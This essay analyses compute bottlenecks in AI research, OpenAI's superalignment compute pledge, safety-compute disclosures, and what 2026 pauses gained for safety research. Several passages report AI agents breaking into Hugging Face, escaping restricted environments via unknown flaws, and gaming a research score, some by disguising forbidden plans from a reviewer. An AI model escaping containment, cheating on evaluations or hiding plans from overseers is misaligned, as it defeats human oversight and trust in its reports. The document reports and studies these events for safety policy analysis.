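How much a chip shortage would slow research also depends on whether people, or AI systems that do their work, can make up for missing experiments. They might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a lack of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

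Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The companies were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over that period, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more computation per researcher, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other.

Using the raw amount of research computation, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation of 2.58, which suggests that researchers can replace computation fairly easily. But experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments a company could run at near the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically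 indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The table shows what these values imply if labour and experiments start with equal weight and a developer gets ten times as much labour, for example from AI systems, but no more experiments. The middle row uses the AI Futures Model's default setting, which makes coding labour and experiment compute slightly harder to substitute for each other than in the standard case of 1.

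| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times |
| 0.87 | 2.9 times |
| 0 | no change |

An elasticity below 1 limits how far extra labour can raise research effort, but that limit may be distant. At 0.87, even unlimited labour would raise research effort no more than about 87-fold, and few forecasts for the next several years would reach that ceiling.

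Neither estimate is reliable. The companies don't publish how much computation they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would matter little if the real ratio stayed constant. But if the real ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one based on large experiments, because the assumption fixes the number of such experiments a company can run.

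Accounting for the size of training runs also reduced the estimate based on raw computation from 2.58 to about zero. The estimate should have stayed roughly the same if it described research correctly, so the drop is some evidence that experiments need to grow as models grow.

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Some forecasts leave this problem out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model published in October 2026, describes when AI can replace human researchers but omits the possibility that a lack of experiments holds research back.

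### When better algorithms speed up research

The slowdown in the worked example depends on research effort staying flat when chips and staff do. But better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which can do more of the research. R then rises with A, and if the effect is strong enough, each doubling of A takes less time than the last even without new hardware. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

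They conclude that it requires

r × e × c > 1,

where r is the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), e is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and c is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. They use 1 for r. For c they use 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

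The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research.

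This conclusion depends on the disputed estimates of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume a 3-fold gain per year. If the gain were 10-fold and research effort still tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so 9% would be enough. At a gain of about 7-fold per year, 9% would just meet the threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than 3-fold, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its internal coding systems' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

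The value of c is also uncertain, because it comes from the effect of more training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. If many algorithmic improvements help only in larger runs, c would be lower when hardware is fixed, and self-sustaining acceleration would be harder to reach.

An acceleration could also be brief. If AI systems improve only one part of the training process, the remaining parts soon take up most of the computation. And some parts have little room for improvement. For example, software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

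An experiment by METR on making the training of a small language model faster gives some evidence of such limits. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the returns to spending on their work fell much more slowly.

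## Compute promised to safety research

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to research how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

The promise can mean a fixed amount of hardware or a share of the company's total, which grows as the company does. OpenAI's hardware grew about 17-fold in the two years after 2023, so the difference between the two meanings is large.

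News outlets differed from the start on what the pledge covered. The Decoder took it to mean 20% of "today's secured computing power", which is a fixed amount. The South China Morning Post wrote of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include hardware that had not yet arrived. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). His comment omits the words "secured to date", so it sounds like a fifth of all the computation OpenAI would ever run.

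### What each reading is worth

The most literal reading of the promise is a fixed block of hardware that safety researchers can use for four years. If "secured" covered only the roughly 103,000 H100e OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the block would be about 21,000 H100e. OpenAI probably had fewer than 103,000 in July, and rounding in its power figures alone could put the block anywhere from 15,000 to 26,000 H100e.

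If OpenAI's hardware grew at a steady percentage rate within each year, it averaged about 214,000 H100e in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. The table shows how much of this compute would have gone to safety research under each reading, in thousands of H100e-years.

| Reading | 2024 | 2025 | Share of computing, 2024–2025 | Share of hardware, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's computing | 43 | 180 | 20% | 20% |
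| 5% of each year's computing | 11 | 45 | 5% | 5% |
| 20% of the hardware of 2023, every year | 21 | 21 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the hardware of 2023, every year | 5 | 5 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The 5% readings treat the 20% as a total for the whole period and assign a quarter of it to each year. Over two years, the most generous reading implies about 22 times as much computation as the least generous.

Which reading gives more compute can also change over time. In 2024, the fixed block was almost twice as large as 5% of OpenAI's computing at the time, but in 2025 it was less than half as large.

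The result also depends on whether "secured" included hardware OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If its contracts in July 2023 already covered all the hardware it would have by the end of 2024, the block would grow to 77,000 H100e as the chips arrived. That is 11% of OpenAI's computing over the two years and 4.4% of its hardware at the end of 2025. If the contracts covered hardware arriving through the end of 2025, the pledge would equal 20% of all its computing until then.

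OpenAI later ordered far more computing hardware than it had working. In a letter to the company, US Senator Elizabeth Warren cited its September 2025 agreement to buy at least 10 GW of computing power from Nvidia. A fifth of that would be 2 GW, slightly more than all the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. We don't know what it had under contract in July 2023, but counting orders as "secured" compute could easily make the promise several times larger.

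### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. He cited half a dozen people who knew the team's work. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

According to these sources, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than the promised share. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but leadership routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. After he left, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

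There was also no agreed way to calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The reported facts rule out the first schedule, which would have given the team a full fifth of the 2023 hardware from the beginning, but not the other two. OpenAI could therefore refuse the team's requests in 2024 without clearly breaking its promise.

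Waiting would also make the promise much easier to keep. A block of 20,600 H100e provides about 82,000 H100e-years over four years, an amount OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could provide in 17 days. At $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, the block would cost $1.1 to $1.8 billion over the four years, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone.

OpenAI's research plan gave it a reason to use some of the compute late. The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it with "vast amounts of compute". But the team first had to develop the methods for building and testing such a system, and its requests for compute to do this work were refused.

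### One team or the whole company

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. They left the words "secured to date" out of their description of the commitment. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company still upheld the commitment. He described it as at least 20% of the resources OpenAI "had secured", to be allocated over multiple years, and said it had always applied to safety work across the company.

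Kwon's wording is consistent with a fixed amount of compute, but most people probably didn't notice. BNN Bloomberg (2024) summarised the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. NDTV reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then posted that the company was committed to "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety efforts across the entire company. Taken literally, Altman's version is a much bigger promise than Kwon's.

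The original announcement partly supports OpenAI on who would get the compute. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, the compute was for aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI described as an addition to its existing work on making current models safe. Extending the pledge to all safety work therefore made it easier to meet.

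In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest internal work, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). At that rate, monitoring work on 103,000 H100e, about 6% of the hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would take as much hardware as the whole block promised to safety research in 2023. Monitoring may well be a good use of chips, but it is operating overhead, and researchers don't learn how to align a superintelligence from it alone.

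### Shares, totals and fixed amounts

A developer can promise safety research a fixed amount of compute or a share of its current compute. The two promises are equivalent if the developer's total compute stays constant. If the total grows, the fixed amount's share of it shrinks by the same factor. With 4-fold annual growth, a fixed amount that starts as 20% of the total is 5% after one year and 1.25% after two. The fixed amount is the stronger promise only if total compute falls, since halving the total, for example, would double the fixed amount's share.

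A third kind of promise is a share of total computation, for example 20% of everything the developer performs between 2023 and 2027. This is the easiest to put off. Suppose a developer has always given a share a to safety research and then raises it to b. After n years, the share of its total computation that has gone to safety is

b − (b − a) / gⁿ.

The table shows the result when a developer raises the share from 2% to 20%.

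| Yearly growth factor, g | Share of the total after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 7.1% | 10.8% |
| 2.5 | 12.8% | 17.1% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 18.9% |

Compute has grown so fast in recent years that one year at the higher share can make up for most of a long period of neglect, if the share is measured over the whole period. OpenAI did about 81% of its 2024–2025 computing in 2025. If it had given safety research nothing in 2024 and 25% in 2025, it would have met a promise of 20% of the two-year total, even though safety researchers would have had no compute in 2024.

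The share can also be misleading in the other direction, because a developer can cut it by three quarters and still give its safety researchers more compute than before. For OpenAI, 5% of its 2025 compute was slightly more than 20% of its 2024 compute. Judging what the researchers can do therefore requires the amount as well as the percentage. The percentage is more informative about the developer's priorities, or about whether safety research is keeping up with the rest of the company.

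### What developers have disclosed since

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself, so it was below 6% for the rest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI systems perform, and how well people oversee those systems.

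The 6% figure is a measurement of one week and doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep the share at that level. It also covers only research and development. If half of Anthropic's hardware did that work, the 6% would be 3% of the total, or about 36,000 of the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The company had probably added a good deal of hardware by July. Anthropic's 6% is probably more hardware than OpenAI's 20% was in 2023, though the percentage is much smaller.

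Anthropic considers the figures conservative because it counted as capability work any work that advanced safety and capability equally. It also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

News reports soon confused the figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which changes both the total that the percentage is measured against and the kind of work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treated the 12% as the share of research compute used for AI-driven research. Soni's and Business Today's accounts agree and are more likely to be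 right.

Developers can also commit people and time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. These employees will need compute, but we can't infer from their number how much they will get.

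The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed that if automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff from the dangerous activities to new applications or to research on safety and society's resilience. The amount moved would depend on how much the dangerous work was using at the time, so it would grow with the industry. But a company could move all of it to applications.

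*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by limiting the compute used to make models more capable, which raises the same problem. In its example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from about 20% to 51%, so most of the freed compute goes to customers. A limit on capabilities research therefore doesn't commit a company to safety research unless it also sets a minimum for safety.

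### What a checkable pledge would specify

A pledge should first state whether its percentage applies to all of a developer's computing or only to research and development, and whether contracted hardware counts. For OpenAI in 2025, 20% of all computing was about 180,000 H100e on average, compared with about 90,000 for 20% of research and development computing.

Developers should state their promises in H100e-hours, because they could meet a promise of plain chip-hours by giving safety researchers their oldest chips. Only hours in which researchers use the chips should count, because otherwise a developer could meet its target with spare or broken machines.

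The developer should also meet the target in every quarter. Unused chip-hours are lost, and a target for the whole period would allow the same delay as OpenAI's wording. Safety researchers would need to use their share without asking for approval each time, to avoid the refusals that Kahn described.

Safety research is the hardest part of such a promise to define. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer. This prevents a developer from relabelling ordinary product work as safety research, but it could exclude useful research. For example, one of the Superalignment team's aims was a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Such a method would probably also make models more capable, so much of that work might not count. Work that deliberately trains misaligned models to see whether tests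 can detect them would probably count.

A strict rule also gives researchers a reason to avoid useful methods that have commercial value. It might be better to report work with both safety and commercial value as a separate category. Monitoring and the safety tests required before a release should probably have their own categories too, since the compute they use grows with the developer's products even if no one does new research.

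For verification, Dean and Larsen propose that companies log each workload's chip-hours, chip type, owner, code and data. AI systems and people would classify the workloads. About every two weeks, each company would publish the totals, its conversion rates between chips, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as non-capabilities work. These projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to appear. An outside auditor would verify the report, and false reports should carry legal penalties.

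A company could still cheat by using outside computers that don't appear in the logs or by misclassifying research. Dean and Larsen think additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, an audit could check whether capabilities research has fallen from 66% to 20%. But in their example of a company that isn't slowing down, all non-capabilities research takes up only 4%. The same audit couldn't tell whether that company had doubled its safety research or stopped it, so verifying a pledge of a few percent would require more precise records than verifying a slowdown.

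## How much safety research can be done before a given level of AI

Slower growth in computing gives safety researchers more years before AI becomes dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily give them more computation. How much it helps therefore depends on what their research needs. The argument for slowing down has three premises:

- Safety knowledge accumulates, so what matters is how much research people complete before dangerous AI arrives.
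- The inputs to this research are human work, which grows with the calendar, and computation, which grows with the installed base.
- A dangerous capability arrives when total computation reaches a certain level.

### A worked example

Nobody knows what that level is. Suppose it is 100 times today's total, or about 3.4 × 10³¹ operations, and that today's total built up at 3.3-fold yearly growth. Today's total then equals 0.84 years of computation at the current rate, and the world still has to perform 99 times as much, which is 83 years of computation at the current rate. If the rate grows by a factor of g per year, the number of years, t, follows from

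(gᵗ − 1) / ln g = 83.

The table assumes that safety research always gets 5% of computation and that 1,000 people work on it.

| Yearly growth of the computing rate | Years until the level | Researcher-years | Computation for safety research | Part of it that comes in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 3.9 | 3,900 | 5 times today's total | 70% |
| 2-fold | 5.9 | 5,900 | 5 times today's total | 51% |
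| None | 83 | 83,000 | 5 times today's total | 1% |

Safety research gets the same amount of computation in every row, however fast computing grows, because the dangerous level is itself an amount of computation. Slower growth does allow more human work before that level is reached, with 50% more at 2-fold growth and 21 times as much at a flat computing rate.

If both researchers and computation matter, the gain is in between. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives researchers a weight of two thirds and computation one third. With those weights, compared with 3.3-fold growth, the field would complete 36% more research with 2-fold growth and nine times as much with a flat rate.

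A delay adds more research if the field is growing, because the extra years come when the field is largest. If the number of researchers grew by 30% per year from 1,000, they would supply 6,700 researcher-years at 3.3-fold growth in compute and 14,000 at 2-fold growth.

The example uses 3.3 because that was the average growth of chip sales from 2022 to 2025. At the more recent pace of 2.5-fold, the level would be five years away.

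People currently seem to be the scarcer input. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, because the field has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them.

### Whether old safety research keeps its value

Safety research done on today's models may not apply to later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

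The effect on the example depends on why research loses its value. The next table shows how many researcher-years' worth of useful knowledge the 1,000 researchers would have when AI reaches the dangerous level.

| How research loses its value | 3.3-fold growth | 2-fold growth | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 3,900 | 5,900 | 83,000 |
| By half every year | 1,300 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| By half with every tenfold increase in total computation | 2,100 | 3,300 | 64,000 |

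If knowledge lost half its value every year, even an 80-year delay would gain almost nothing, because researchers would lose old knowledge as fast as they gained new. But safety research becomes outdated mostly because the models change, and they would change more slowly if computing grew more slowly. The last row is therefore more realistic, and there slower growth helps by about the same proportion as in the original example.

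Slower growth also gives researchers more time with the models that matter most, those built as total computation approaches the dangerous level. The total takes 1.9 years to rise from a tenth of that level to the level itself at 3.3-fold annual growth, and 3.2 years at 2-fold growth.

### If danger depends on something other than total computation

Dangerous capability may depend instead on the rate of computation, since developers train each model on the chips they have at the time. The rate would reach a dangerous level of 100 times today's in 3.9 years if it grew 3.3-fold a year, in 6.6 years if it doubled each year, and never if it stayed flat. Slower growth would therefore give safety research more computation as well as more time. The 5% share would provide 1.7 times as much computation at 2-fold growth as at 3.3-fold growth.

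Better algorithms weaken the case for slowing hardware, because they bring the dangerous level closer even if nobody installs another chip. Suppose that the level depends on total effective compute so far, and that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year. To make the results comparable, the last column below uses a level that also takes 3.9 years to reach if all growth continues.

| Yearly growth of the computing rate | Years if algorithms don't matter | Years if algorithms keep improving 3-fold per year |
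|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2-fold | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| None | 83 | 7.4 |

A complete stop in hardware growth then gains only three and a half years. This estimate is too pessimistic if algorithms also improve more slowly without new chips for experiments. If research effort on algorithms also stopped growing, the level would be 29 or 73 years away, depending on which of the two earlier assumptions about the research stock holds. The 83 years in the original example are therefore an upper limit, and how much time a hardware freeze gains depends mostly on how fast algorithms would improve without new chips.

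### AI systems as safety researchers

The example counts human researchers, but AI systems may soon do much of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this at Anthropic in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small open models to fix one fault at a time. The ten faults were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), concealing uncertainty, obeying instructions hidden in data, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

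For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and shared the result with the others. A method's score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The score was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them. A method was disqualified if it clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Agents were not allowed to copy answers from Claude or another stronger model, or to train on the benchmarks.

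According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten faults. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, also submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

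The size of the agents' advantage also depends on the human baseline. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human ideas closed 20%. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

This kind of research needs little computation. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes about 75 chip-hours. An agent cost about $4 per hour to run, compared with $150 per hour for a human researcher, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than one human working day. If Anthropic uses about 36,000 H100e for safety research, as its disclosures suggest, it has enough chips to train models for about 7,000 such searches at once. Running Claude and the evaluations would take additional chips. For faults like these, neither researcher-years nor the 5% share would limit the research much.

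But the agents needed several good benchmarks for each fault. When they worked with only one, their methods did not carry over to other tests. Someone still has to discover the fault and work out how to measure it, and new or rare faults may have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight of the 39, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The agents' written reasoning often revealed the cheating, but this may not be true of future models.

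### Experiments that take days

More chips and AI researchers let a field run more experiments at once, but it can't plan an experiment that depends on a result it doesn't have yet. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. They expect harder faults to appear only when agents work for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe a fault reliably. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

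If a round of experiments takes a week, including interpretation, researchers can complete about 200 rounds in sequence before AI reaches the dangerous level with 3.3-fold growth, and about 300 with 2-fold growth. More hardware wouldn't change either number much. This is probably the best reason to think that calendar time matters even if AI does most of the research. But it rests on an expectation about future faults, and no one has measured what share of safety research has to happen in sequence.

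### Leaving safety research to later AI

If computation grows 3.3-fold a year, 70% of the computation before the dangerous level happens in the last year. A developer might therefore plan to do most of its safety research in that year, with AIs as the researchers. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar plan to build an automated alignment researcher and then run it on a vast amount of hardware. Anthropic also says it may want Claude to align its stronger successors once Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans.

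Chen and colleagues ran an early test of that idea. They had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using an early version that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with all of its alignment training, closed 72%. However, the 65% is a score on Petri, an automated test that places a model in difficult conversations, and Sonnet had optimised its attempts for that same test. Anthropic's training also had to cover much more than these ten faults.

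*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a plan to automate alignment research can fail even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Many important questions in alignment have no clear test of success, and people are bad at judging the answers. The AI systems could make systematic errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice, leaving the developer confident in a dangerous model. This is worse than failing to find a solution and knowing it, because the developer could then stop.

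Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research. They chose their ten faults partly because they could use benchmarks rather than human opinion to judge whether a fix worked.

If people have to check the work, calendar time becomes important again. Suppose AI systems can do safety research once total computation reaches half of the dangerous level. The computation left for them is the same at any growth rate, but the time left for people to check their results is 7 months at 3.3-fold annual growth, a year at 2-fold annual growth, and 42 years at a flat rate. Slowing down therefore still helps, even with AI labour, unless people can trust the results without much checking or AI systems can do the checking reliably.

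### What stopped in the 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, but neither stopped AI development as a whole.

| Developer and time | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August, two weeks | Training of its most powerful models, including its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September, 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape |
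| Anthropic, November to January, at least six weeks | Pre-training of its next model | Other research and development |

The August pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, OpenAI used the smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether its new safeguards worked. The largest run was still on hold when the report appeared.

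In September, OpenAI paused training again because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents in the security tests found unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI made this public on 23 October and said it had blocked internet access during training. On 22 October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified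 this.

OpenAI's pauses therefore improved security more than they added to knowledge about alignment. The September pause may have slowed automated safety research, because the frontier models that OpenAI stopped using internally are its best automated researchers.

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), alongside proposals for legislation and not in response to an incident. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That explains how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, not how much time it gains for safety. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pre-training and moved on to post-training, as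 it would have done anyway. Nothing Anthropic has published rules this out.

Using a forecasting model, the AI Futures Project estimated that the arrival of dangerous capabilities would be delayed by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The delay is short because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. A delay of 2 to 3 days would give 1,000 safety researchers 5 to 8 more researcher-years. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security. They would contribute over 100 person-years in one year, though part of that will be security work. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. For safety research, the change in staff probably matters far more than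 the delay.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland's model predicts that if developers applied the same wait to every improvement from now on, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation, the delays would be about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for office work. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

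The rule restricts only capabilities research, so safety researchers could have the new model to themselves for two weeks. The estimates of delay don't include this advantage, which would be greatest if AI does a large part of the research.

Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short a wait (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He considers it optimistic to assume that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, and even then the waiting periods would total only 12 weeks.

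### An extra year or two

Amodei argues for slowing down because researchers can learn a great deal about how AI goes wrong from today's models, which they could not from those of 2023. He believes that if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and they used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists four areas he would work on in that time: safer operations (such as better monitoring and training environments), alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and testing.

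In the worked example, growth in the computing rate must fall from 3.3-fold to about 2.4-fold to gain one extra year, and to 2-fold to gain two. If algorithms keep improving at their old pace, even 2-fold growth gains less than a year. The measures developers have taken so far are much smaller than these slowdowns.

Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. Lifland disagrees mainly about how much time safety needs. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI speeds up safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement.

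The choice between the two positions depends on how much more research is needed, which the example can't show. A thousand extra researcher-years are valuable if the field is close to a solution, but may make little difference if it needs 50,000 more.

### Hardware that piles up during a pause

A common objection to pauses is that factories keep making chips, so when a pause ends, developers have much more hardware than when it began and can catch up quickly. This surplus is called a hardware overhang.

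The objection is strong if danger depends on total computation. Suppose developers stop all computation for AI development for one year, starting now, while the installed base keeps growing 3.3-fold. They forgo 2.3 times the computation performed to date, but near the dangerous level they can perform that amount in a week. The one-year pause therefore delays the dangerous level by one week, and the 1,000 researchers gain 19 researcher-years. Development would also restart at 3.3 times the old computing rate, so new models might improve in a jump, leaving researchers less time to study the intermediate steps.

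| One-year pause | Growth of hardware during the pause | Delay of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Starts now | 3.3-fold | 1 week |
| Starts now | 1.8-fold | 6 months |
| Starts now | None | 1 year |
| Starts one year before the level | 3.3-fold | 5 months |

One reply is that hardware would grow more slowly during a pause, since companies buy chips expecting to earn money from better models. If hardware grew 1.8-fold, half the usual pace on a logarithmic scale, the same pause would gain six months. This reply is more convincing for long pauses than for short ones, because developers have already ordered many of the chips they will receive next year and could use new chips to serve customers during a pause in training. The short pauses of 2026 didn't noticeably reduce demand. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled from a year earlier in the quarter that included both of OpenAI's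 pauses.

Developers also can't make up for missed research with chips alone. If a one-year pause stops experiments as well as large training runs, algorithms may hardly improve during it. Assuming efficiency otherwise triples every year, the pause would then delay the dangerous level by about six months, even if hardware kept growing 3.3-fold a year. A pause like Anthropic's, which lets other research continue, doesn't have this advantage.

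The timing of a pause also matters. A year-long pause just before the dangerous level delays it by five months instead of one week, because the missed year would have contributed far more computation. Researchers would also have more relevant models to study, as Amodei argues. But nobody knows when AI is one year away from that level, and a pause that comes too late gains nothing.

Developers could also use the idle hardware for safety research. If half of a developer's chips normally do research and development, switching that half to safety research for six weeks would provide as much computation as 5% of all its chips would in 60 weeks. Human researchers probably couldn't make good use of that much computation at such short notice, but automated ones might, at least for faults with good benchmarks.

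A pause can also end gradually. If developers had to limit how fast they increased computation for capabilities research after the pause, they could not use all the new chips for that research at once. Lifland favours such caps over rules that block a model only when it reaches a certain capability. But the extra chips would still exist, and a company that left the agreement could quickly move them from serving customers to training, so a cap works only as long as someone can verify it.
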